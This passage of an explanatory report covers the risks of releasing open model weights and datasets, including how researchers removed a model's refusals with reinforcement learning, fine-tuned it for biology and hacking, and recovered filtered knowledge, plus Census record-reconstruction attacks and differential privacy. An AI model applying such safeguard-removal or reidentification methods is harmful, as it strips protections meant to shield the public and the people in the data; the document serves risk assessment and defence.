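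In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text an attacker needs before a filtered model predicts new medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with a billion parameters, the attacker needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. As an added defence, they trained another model in which every 50 ordinary training steps were followed by one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. This raised the amount needed to 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many. An attacker could still undo the defence with about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in pretraining.

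Here, 100,000 tokens were enough, while 305 million were not enough in *Deep Ignorance*. The models were smaller and medicine is a far broader topic, but the main reason is probably that the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting articles by learning how doctors write, without learning many facts, while the biology test measured factual knowledge. Neither figure predicts how many tokens would be enough for real weapons knowledge, which nobody has tested publicly.

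Filtering also fails if somebody gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer in front of each, and the filtered models did well. Adding another safeguard after pretraining prevented this, but combining the passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence they had. They point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it. This is a fair answer for single facts, but less so for a capable model that can combine fifty papers and explain how they apply to the attacker's problem.

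Filters also miss some harmful text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes labelling it accurately at this scale as a critical challenge. Filtering is better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic, presumably because producing toxic text takes no special expertise.

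### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to do what a capable attacker would do with them afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

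They first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and expert material, and another for hacking, on 264 practice challenges.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused requests. It still scored below o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, on every internal biology test but one, where it led by one point. Outside testers found it about equal to o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level, at which a model would significantly help a beginner create a known biological threat. The hacking version barely improved, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network break-ins without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b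 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, even after this training.

This is a much better test than counting refusals in the released version. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the model's full ability. They gave it simple tools, used small training sets, and did not restore the documents that had been filtered out of its training data. The filtering apparently made little difference. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a comparable model trained without that cut, evidently because the remaining data was enough.

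The reported hacking failures may not be permanent, because the model mostly failed at general tasks rather than at hacking itself. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Developers are trying hard to fix these faults, for good reasons.

### How a published model improves

A browser, a better prompt, more attempts at each problem or some fine-tuning can raise a model's test score, and people keep inventing such methods after its weights are published. Not all of them work. When Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer biology questions and took the most common answer, the score didn't improve. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional hacking challenges. An attacker couldn't make that many attempts on a live network without being noticed, but could make them in private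 while searching public code for flaws.

Moonshot's models show how large the gain from further training can be. The weights of Kimi K3 were public by early August 2026, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the same model with much more training after the pretraining stage, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

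| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Someone who tested K3 in August would have seen it fail two tasks in three. Less than three months later, a model trained further from the same starting point passed more than 90%. Moonshot has far more computing power than a criminal gang, so this doesn't mean that anyone who downloaded K3 could have done the same, though a government might have. O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. This caveat becomes more important as the weights get older.

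The score dropped from 90.5% to 81% because Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls the company's frank account of this unusual for a model launch, and Moonshot does deserve credit for publishing both numbers. The cut doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed only about a sixth of what K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3. Most of the hacking skill probably came with general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The filter also applied only to the later training, and anyone with the weights can now train the model on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

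### Weights as a release of data

A model may also be able to reproduce some of its training text, particularly text that appeared many times. If so, publishing its weights also releases that text, including any private letters or medical notes that were included by accident.

Having the weights makes extraction easier, because an attacker can try as often as they like without anyone noticing and can calculate exactly how likely the model is to produce a given passage. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each token of a 50-token passage right. Its chance of reciting the whole passage in one attempt is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. A tester who tries once will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing it. The attacker still has to recognize the right version among the wrong ones, and better methods may later make that easier.

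Public tests of this kind are still crude. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists an automated check of whether an earlier Kimi model reproduces passages from literature. The model passed on only 76 of 256 items. It passed all 30 items in a similar check with news articles. Famous books appear on thousands of websites, so the first result is weak evidence about whether a model would reproduce a private e-mail that appeared once in its training data. The second result shows only that one way of prompting the model didn't extract the articles.

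If a developer finds patient records in the training data after publishing a model's weights, it is too late to remove them from the published weights. Unlearning the records before publication is a poor remedy because fine-tuning may bring the text back. Removing personal data before training is safer.

### Tests worth running

1. Remove the refusals, then run every test of dangerous ability on that version. A low score on the original may only mean that the model declined to answer.
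2. Have outside teams retrain the model, using many methods and settings, and report what they spent. Ignore attacks that ruin the model's general ability.
3. Keep retraining until the protection gives way or the money runs out, and publish the whole curve. A safeguard that fails after 11,000 steps would pass a test of 10,000.
4. Give the model web search, specialist software and the documents that the filter removed, first without retraining and then with it.
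5. Let the strongest available model design the attack and write the training examples, on secure machines. Then do the same to the developer's previous open model. How far its score has risen since its own release gives a rough idea of what to expect.
6. Before training begins, plant some invented passages in the data, some once and some many times. Afterwards, count how many attempts it takes to get each one back.

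Even the deliberately dangerous version from the second step is a risk if somebody steals it. OpenAI did not publish its own.

### The marginal-risk argument

A published model adds danger only to the extent that it lets people do things they couldn't have done otherwise. This added danger, called marginal risk, should fall over time. In 2030, a criminal who wants help with hacking will probably not choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, because better models will be available. Old medical records are different, because publishing a newer diagnosis doesn't make an older one less private.

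OpenAI relied partly on this argument. It found that at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. OpenAI had not given those other models the same dangerous training, so it probably underestimated what they could already do. Moonshot's cut likewise put K3.1 Pro below rather than above DeepSeek's model on the hacking test.

Publishing weights also has benefits. Outsiders can examine an open model, and companies can use it on confidential code or records without sending them to anyone. Researchers learned much of what they know about weak safeguards from open models, which nearly every experiment described above used. Withholding a model may also achieve little if a similar one soon appears elsewhere. The UK institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A short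 delay can still give defenders time to fix software before the weights are released. According to the headline of *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing that model's weights because of cybersecurity risk.

Developers who compare each release only with the last one can overlook how small increases add up. If ten developers in turn publish a model that scores two points higher than the best open one, the best open score rises by 20 points, although no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

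The argument also assumes that better open models will keep coming. For an attacker, a better closed model doesn't fully replace an open one, because its provider can refuse requests, keep records and call the police. If developers decided that new models were too dangerous to publish, the last open one would remain the best unsupervised model, and its marginal risk would rise with age as people kept improving it. A developer can't assume that its model will soon be obsolete, since that depends on what others publish. It therefore needs to set, before testing begins, an absolute limit on the capabilities it will accept in the model after the strongest retraining anyone can give it.

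## Estimating how long a protection will last

A test shows what an attacker can do on the day of the test. Whoever releases a dataset or a model also needs a rough idea of how many years the protection will hold.

### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers plan with a rule named after Michele Mosca, who wrote *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years an organization needs to switch to a safer method, and Z the years until somebody can break the current one. If X + Y > Z, there is already a problem, because a message sent on the last day before the switch must stay secret for another X years. If X is 7, Y is 5 and Z is 10, messages sent in the fourth and fifth years will still be sensitive when the current method is broken.

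Y, the time needed to change methods, is irrelevant for copies that are already out, because changing methods can't protect them. A release is therefore safe if the sensitivity period (how long disclosure would do harm) is shorter than the protection lifetime (how long until some attacker will pay what a break costs). Y still matters to a publisher that keeps releasing data. A hospital that posts a table every month and needs two years to change its method will publish 24 more tables with the old method.

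The rule's weakness is that nobody knows Z. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) describes the inequality as a yes-or-no rule applied to a single guess. Suppose an agency's files must stay secret for six years, its switch will take four, and it guesses that a code-breaking quantum computer is 12 years away. Six plus four is less than 12, so the rule gives no warning. But the 26 experts surveyed by Mosca and Piani in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* put the chance of such a machine within ten years at 28 to 49%. Few agencies would knowingly accept that risk. *GAUGE* (2026) instead treats the timing of a switch as a probability problem, with Mosca's inequality as the special case in which the date is known.

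### A yearly chance of defeat

The simplest way to allow for an unknown date is to assume that the protection has the same chance h of failing in every year. Its chance of lasting t years is then

(1 − h)<sup>t</sup>

With an illustrative annual failure probability h of 10%, the protection lasts five years with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, and 30 years with probability 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. It has an even chance of failing within about six and a half years.

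How long a record needs protection depends on what it contains. Most of a location trace stops being sensitive when the person moves house or changes jobs, so five years is a reasonable sensitivity period, unless the trace includes a visit to a clinic or a women's shelter. A person can lose a job or a custody case over a psychiatric history for as long as they live, say another 30 years. A genome also exposes relatives, and a child born in 2040 will share half of a genome that a parent published in 2026. Its sensitivity period therefore keeps growing after release, and 80 years is a low estimate. If the protection has a 10% chance of being defeated each year, it will last 80 years in about one case in 4,500.

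A constant rate is a simplification, and expert opinion on quantum computers doesn't fit it well. The ten-year range of 28 to 49% implies 3.2 to 6.5% a year, but the same experts gave 51 to 70% for 15 years, which implies 7 to 10% a year over the last five. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gave a ten-year range of 19 to 34%, so the implied yearly rate also rose by more than half between the two editions.

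A protection's clean record is only weak evidence that h is low. If h were 26% a year, a protection would still have about a 5% chance of surviving ten years. Ten years without a defeat therefore make rates above 26% implausible but do not rule out lower ones. Even this bound assumes that future attackers will be no better than past ones.

### From a cost to a date

For protections that rest on effort, the cost of an attack is a better guide. An attack on one person becomes worthwhile when the cost of a correct name, C, falls to the value of that name to the attacker, V. If the cost falls by a factor of r every year, this happens after

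t = ln(C / V) / ln(r) years

An estimate of C can start from the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid. If each attempt costs $4 and one in 20 succeeds, each correct name costs $80. The assumed success rate is low because most people are harder to find than the Hacker News users in that test.

Several studies have measured r. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of AI of a given quality fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026, a factor of about 3.4. Nearly all of the fall came from new models rather than price cuts on existing ones, so an attacker has to keep switching models to benefit. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) priced whole tests instead of single words of output, and found that the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or programming fell five- to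 tenfold a year. In the slowest plausible case, only the hardware improves. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, a factor of about 1.5.

V is the hardest number to find because attackers don't publish it, so the table gives the number of years until the attack becomes profitable for a range of illustrative values of V.

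| Value of a correct name | Cost falls 1.5-fold a year | Cost falls 3.4-fold a year | Cost falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (a stalker, a blackmailer) | Pays already | Pays already | Pays already |
| $10 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| $1 (a fraudster with a long list) | 10.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| $0.10 (an advertiser) | 16.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

To turn a row into a yearly chance that protection fails, the releaser has to assign a probability to each column. Suppose the middle column gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. A person worth $1 is still protected after five years only in the slow case, so their chance of still being protected is 25%. This is equivalent to a yearly chance of failure of about 24%, since 0.76<sup>5</sup> is about 0.25. A person worth ten cents has a 75% chance of still being protected after five years, equivalent to a yearly chance of failure under 6%. Protection can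 therefore last much longer for some people in a dataset than for others, and the release as a whole is protected only as long as its most valuable member is.

This calculation leaves out auxiliary data, which raises the success rate and so lowers C. Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The comparison is between different people, but it suggests that one person becomes easier to match as they keep posting. A fifteenfold rise in the success rate cuts the cost of a name as much as two and a quarter years of falling prices at the middle rate. A releaser can test this directly by repeating the attack with extra facts about each person and measuring how fast the success rate rises.

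The curve is not a reliable guide to how far the cost of an attack will fall. An attacker also has to pay to check names and contact victims, and those costs may not fall as fast. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that the price decline may slow, because very small models may never make good agents and because cheap models tend to do better on tests than in use. However, prices fell fastest for the most demanding work. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band of scores on a science test and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. An attack that needs the best model of 2026 may therefore be expensive now but cheap two years later.

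The method also doesn't suit a protection that fails for everybody at once. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* criticizes Mosca's inequality for not distinguishing systems where each conversation needs its own attack from systems where one key opens the whole collection. When one key opens everything, the attacker's cost per person is the cost of a single break divided by the number of people it exposes. A $1 million break is too expensive for one diary, but for ten million patient files it costs ten cents per file.

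### How forecasts have fared

Both methods depend on guesses about the future of AI, and people have been making guesses with specific dates for long enough that their accuracy can be checked.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the first 38 results with the predictions. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. They were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Even their combined forecasts did no better than a program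 that extended the current trend.

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 of them, most of whom expected very rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress in programming. Their worst miss on a benchmark was Cybench, a set of professional hacking tasks. The best score was 35% when they made their forecasts, and they predicted 62%, but models reached 82%. This miss matters for planning around protections because hacking is the skill in the survey most closely related to breaking them. Some forecasters had failed to extend the existing trend, and many assumed that laboratories would be reluctant to report high scores.

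Forecasters have also expected progress sooner than it came. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. The paper that introduced it in early 2025 gave a best score of 8%. That March, a question opened on the forecasting site Metaculus about the best score before 2026, and *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) shows a median answer of 64.6%, from only 14 people. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) puts the record at 38.3% on 2 February 2026, about 26 points below that forecast. By November, however, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the forecast score was reached less than a year late. That model had tools, which the early ones did not, so part of the rise from 8% reflects easier conditions.

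A releaser cares more about dates than scores, and these errors are tolerable when measured in time. The scenario *AI 2027* was off by a similar margin in one case. It had company valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, while AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives OpenAI's valuation as $500 billion in October. AI Futures Project also concedes that AI has sped up AI research less than the group predicted.

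### Discoveries that no trend predicts

Forecasts of single discoveries have done much worse. In late 2025, the Metaculus page *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) showed a median date of December 2059 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, about 33 years earlier than forecast. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

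Only 21 people had contributed to that forecast, but the 61 who predicted when somebody would next solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, also did badly. Their median prediction was September 2031, with a range from October 2028 to February 2036. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to another of the problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey of specialists, had reported a median chance of 60% that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

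Test scores are easier to predict than the breaking of a cipher because they are averages. One surprising answer among 2,500 moves the score by 0.04 percentage points, so the score rises fairly smoothly even if each question is solved suddenly. A cipher is more like a single question. It stays secure until someone has the right idea, and the progress leading to that idea may not show in any published number, as with the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026.

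A new idea can also make an attack much easier all at once. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) describes a 2025 algorithm that cut the estimated resources needed to break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA encryption, on a quantum computer about twentyfold. A forecast that extended the earlier estimates at the rate AI chips improve would have predicted that reduction seven and a half years too late.

A publisher can allow for this by adding a yearly chance of a sudden break to the estimate from the cost curve. Suppose the curve puts the attack eight years away, and the chance of a discovery is 5% a year. The probability that the protection lasts five years is then 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%, rather than the near certainty implied by the curve alone. Sudden breaks also tend to happen together, because one new model may identify interviewees, fill in redactions and strip protective noise. A publisher with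 twenty releases therefore can't assume that only one or two will fail in a bad year.

### If the estimate is wrong by a factor of three

Estimating the yearly chance of defeat this way gives only a rough figure. The table therefore shows how likely a protection is to outlast the sensitivity period if the true yearly chance is 10%, a third of that, or three times that.

| Record and illustrative sensitivity period | 3.3% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
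|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid, 1 month | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |
| Location trace, 5 years | 84% | 59% | 17% |
| Psychiatric history, 30 years | 36% | 4% | 0.002% |
| Genome, 80 years | 7% | 0.02% | Practically zero |

In every column, the bid is safe, and the psychiatric history and the genome are more likely than not to come out. The answer depends on the estimate only for the location trace, and there the releaser shouldn't base the decision on the estimate. The protection has an even chance of failing within 20 years at the lowest rate and within two at the highest. At any of these rates, content that stays sensitive for longer than 20 years will therefore probably lose its protection while it is still sensitive.

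Errors in the cost calculation change the estimated date less than errors in the rate at which prices fall. If today's cost is really three times higher, or a name is worth a third as much, the attack becomes profitable 11 months later at the middle rate of price fall, and less than three years later if only chips improve. The dates in the table vary more than this from one rate to another.

The Riemann forecast was wrong by a factor of more than 30. If the estimated yearly chance of defeat were too high by that much, the conclusion about the long-lived records would change. At a yearly chance of 0.33%, the psychiatric history would have a 90% chance of staying protected. But nobody could know in advance that the chance was so low. To be 95% sure that a genome stays protected for 80 years, the yearly chance has to be below about 0.064%. By the same reasoning as for the ten quiet years, a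 clean record would have to be about 4,700 years long to support a figure that low.

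## Protections that do not depend on weak attackers

Nobody can wait thousands of years to learn whether a protection is good enough for a genome. For some kinds of release, a publisher can instead rely on differential privacy, which provably limits what a result reveals about any one person.

### Two coins and a survey question

The idea is easiest to follow in randomized response, a survey technique Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, long before anyone defined differential privacy. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have taken illegal drugs. Each person first tosses two coins in private. Anyone who gets two heads gives the false answer, and everyone else gives the true one. Each answer is therefore true with probability 3/4, and only the respondent knows whether their answer is true.

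Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a respondent has taken drugs, then sees that she answered "yes". Of 1,000 people like her, 75 of the 100 who have taken drugs would say "yes", and so would 225 of the 900 who haven't. So 75 of the 300 people who say "yes" have taken drugs, and the attacker's estimate should rise from 10% to 25%. No future model can extract more from the answer, because the answer doesn't record how the coins fell. A model with other information about her would start from a different estimate, but the "yes" could still only triple the odds (the chance that she has taken drugs divided by the chance that she hasn't).

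The survey still produces a usable total. If a share p of the population has taken drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, or 1/4 + p/2. If 30% say "yes", p is about 10%. At this level, the survey needs about nine times as many respondents to be as precise as one in which everybody answers truthfully.

Suppose the respondent is surveyed again a year later, tosses the coins afresh, and gives a second "yes". Of the 75 drug users who said "yes" the first time, about 56 say it again, and so do about 56 of the 225 non-users who did. The attacker's estimate of the chance that she uses drugs rises to 50%. After 20 answers with fresh tosses, the answer she gave most often would be the true one nearly 99% of the time. Each new answer also makes the old ones more revealing to anyone who kept them, so the organizers have to decide in advance how many they will collect.

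### The definition

Differential privacy extends this reasoning to any procedure that uses random numbers. A procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can therefore make any result at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely. In the survey, a drug user says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Seeing the result can multiply an attacker's odds for a suspicion about that person's record by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, even if the attacker knows every other record. The table shows how high a 10% suspicion could rise in the worst case.

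| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest estimate after starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 3 | 20 times | 69% |
| 5 | 148 times | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.96% |

Unlike k-anonymity, the definition makes no assumption about the attacker's computer, skill or auxiliary data.

Retroactive defeat always involves running a new computation on an old copy, and differential privacy rules out such defeat through a property called post-processing. Suppose an attacker runs a program on a published result. The results that lead to a given output form a set S, and the inequality already holds for every such set, so the program's output is subject to the same ε as the result itself. This is true of any program, including one that nobody has written yet, as long as it has no further access to the original data.

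Further access weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. Under the basic rule of composition, the ε values of separate releases add up. Two survey answers, each with an ε of ln 3, have a combined ε of 2 ln 3, which allows the odds to rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. More refined rules give a lower total when there are many releases. A publisher therefore sets a privacy budget, a total ε for everything it will ever publish from the same records, and each release uses up part of it. A successor who exceeds the budget in 2045 will weaken the protection of results published in 2026.

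An organization that already holds the true records, such as a hospital, can add the randomness to its totals instead of to each answer. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to hide that change. With ε at 0.1, the published count is off by about 10 on average. An error that size hardly matters for a city with 5,000 diabetics, but it makes the count useless for a village with three.

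The proof covers only the published totals. The true records are still on the hospital's computers, where someone could steal them. The proof also assumes that nobody can predict the random numbers. If the hospital's program generates them with a weak formula, an attacker may one day work them out and subtract the noise. In that case, the protection again depends on a computation being too hard for the attacker.

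### How the Census Bureau rebuilt its own records

Many publishers assume that they don't need to add noise if they release only totals. The US Census Bureau made this assumption in 2010 and later tested it. For that year's census, the Bureau had swapped the records of some households with those of households elsewhere. It then published more than 150 billion figures, many of them for single census blocks, which can have just one resident.

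*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the test. Each published figure is a sum over unknown records, so the tables form a very large set of equations. The equations for one block in Yankton, South Dakota, can be solved without a computer. One table shows that the block has a single resident, who is white, another shows that he is male and aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. Together they give a full record that no single table contains.

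For larger blocks, the researchers used commercial software that solves equations in whole numbers. They used only 34 of the 180 sets of tables, but these held about 5 billion independent figures, or 16 for every resident of the country. When ages were sorted into 38 groups, only one set of records fitted the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Anyone can confirm this without seeing the confidential data.

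The rebuilt records had no names. An attacker would add them by matching the records by address, sex and age with a list of named people, and so learn the race and ethnicity each person had reported. The researchers tried this with commercial data from around 2010, and with a list taken from the census responses to imitate an attacker with accurate information. The table gives the share of correct guesses with the accurate list. Its last column covers people in the uniquely solved blocks whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there, and whose sex and age group nobody else in the block shared.

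| Basis of the guess | Everyone | People who stood out from their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| The most common race and ethnicity in the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| A random choice in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The second group had 3.4 million people. The attack guessed for 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million. With the poorer commercial data, it was correct for 560,000 people, with equally high precision.

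### What the reconstruction proved

Muralidhar (2022) criticised earlier versions of these results in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each attaches different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues calculated how much any two solutions could differ and found that this defence does not hold everywhere. In 70% of blocks there is only one solution, and across the whole country at most 20.1% of records can differ between solutions.

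*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, cites analyses which found that most of the Bureau's matches would be expected by chance. This is a fair criticism for the population as a whole, since guessing the most common race in the block did almost as well as the reconstruction. But that guess was nearly always wrong for people who stood out from their neighbours, so the criticism doesn't apply to them. The history also says that most rebuilt records matched nobody, which is true if the exact age has to match. Only 46.6% of the records then agreed with the original responses, compared with 91.9% when ages were grouped.

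Its remaining objection is harder to answer. It reports no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Gadotti and colleagues likewise know of no successful attack of this type on real published statistics apart from the Bureau's own. Attackers may not think a stranger's race and age are worth the effort, especially when companies sell similar information. So the experiment proved that totals can expose individual records, but it didn't show that anyone had been harmed.

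The low value of race and age is only partly reassuring, because other 2010 tables describe households. Abowd and colleagues did not rebuild those tables, but they point out that they could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. They also published the programs needed to rebuild the records of all 308.7 million people. Anyone who wants to add the household tables can start from those programs, and the Bureau can't add noise to copies of tables that people downloaded years ago.

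Outside researchers have tried a different kind of attack. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) describes a program that ranks rebuilt records by how likely they are to be real, but an attacker can't tell how far down the list to trust. *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) reports tests in which the ranking did not help identify people.

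### The dispute over accuracy

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau replaced swapping with a form of differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 responses and repeated their attack. For the people who stood out, the share of correct guesses fell from 95.2% to 21.8%, about the same as choosing at random. Swapping the records of half of all homes in the country had left it at 77.9%.

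Users of the data complained about the lost accuracy. The system adds noise of the same size to all counts at a given level, such as all counties. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* explains that this distorts small counts relatively more. A disease rate divides the number of cases by the population, so an error of ten residents changes the rate far more in a hamlet than in a city. If a publisher also replaces negative counts with zero, small groups will look larger on average than they are. According to *It’s None of Their Damn Business*, several studies found systematic biases that make the data less useful for social, economic and health research.

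The Bureau responded by raising the privacy budget for some tables. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) approves of the consultation that led to this, but notes that the changes increased the risk of identification and that it "remains to be seen" whether they increased it too much. The drop to 21.8% doesn't settle this, because it measures resistance to one attack. The proof covers untried attacks if ε is small, but with a large ε the publisher is relying mainly on tests against current methods, as it would with an ordinary anonymized table.

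In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), forbids "noise infusion" in any statistical product. The Bureau must prefer coarsening, which means rounding, grouping or giving ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau interprets the ban as covering swapping and synthetic data too. It presents the order as a response to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trusted.

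In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, said that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" and that he expected most political mapmakers to find the resulting data unusable. APDU, an association of data users, predicted less privacy, less usable data or both in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). As of August, the Bureau had no release date for the new one-year figures from its American Community Survey because it was still looking for methods that the order allows.

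The 2010 tables suggest these concerns are justified. Most of the tables for single blocks already grouped ages, but there were so many tables that the attack still succeeded. Coarsening will protect people in the 2030 census only if the Bureau publishes far fewer figures about small areas. If it published the same tables as in 2010 without swapping, a reconstruction would recover people's actual responses instead of swapped ones. The order does not affect the 2020 tables, because every copy already contains the noise. But if the Bureau later published exact new tables from the 2020 responses, an attacker could combine them with the old ones.

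### Limits of the guarantee

Differential privacy doesn't stop people from learning facts about groups. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identify only as white, so anyone can guess a resident's race with that much confidence, even if she never returned her census form. Abowd and colleagues do not count this as a breach, because the guess doesn't depend on her answers. Such a guess can still hurt her if the fact is more sensitive. An insurer that learns from noisy totals that a village has a high rate of kidney disease can raise premiums for everyone who lives there. Better models will probably find more such patterns.

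The protection is also weaker for people whose records resemble each other. If an attacker suspects something about five relatives at once, the odds of that suspicion can rise by a factor of e<sup>5ε</sup>. When ε is 1, that factor is about 148, compared with about 2.7 for one person, which is a serious weakness for genetic data.

Differential privacy fits free text and images badly. With a small ε, the published version of an interview would have to be almost equally likely whichever person had given it. Such a version would contain almost nothing the speaker said. Deciding what counts as one person's record is also hard, since a discharge letter may describe a patient's mother and a street photograph may show forty strangers. A program that adds noise to the choice of each word can truthfully report an ε per word, but the values for all 5,000 words of a transcript add up. Differential privacy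 suits text better when the publisher wants totals, such as how many interviewees mentioned losing work to AI.

### Synthetic data

Some publishers try to avoid the problem by releasing invented records. They train a generator, a statistical model of the real table, and publish the rows it produces. Since no row belongs to a real person, the result may look anonymous by construction.

But the generator was trained on real people's records and can reproduce them. Suppose a hospital's table includes one 97-year-old with a rare blood disease. A generator that copies the table closely may produce a 97-year-old with the same disease and much the same history, and a neighbour will recognize her. If the generator leaves such patients out, the data is safer but no longer useful for studying rare diseases. The publisher can check that no synthetic row is identical to a real one, but this doesn't rule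 out near copies or attacks that compare many rows to work out whether a certain person was in the original table. As before, passing today's tests doesn't show that the data will withstand future attackers.

A publisher of synthetic data can protect the people in the original data by training the generator with differential privacy. Generating rows is then post-processing, so the publisher can release a million of them without using more of the privacy budget. Synthetic data without such a guarantee should go through the same tests as any other anonymized table.

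### Keeping the data and answering questions

Publishers who can't accept noise have other options, and each rests on something different.

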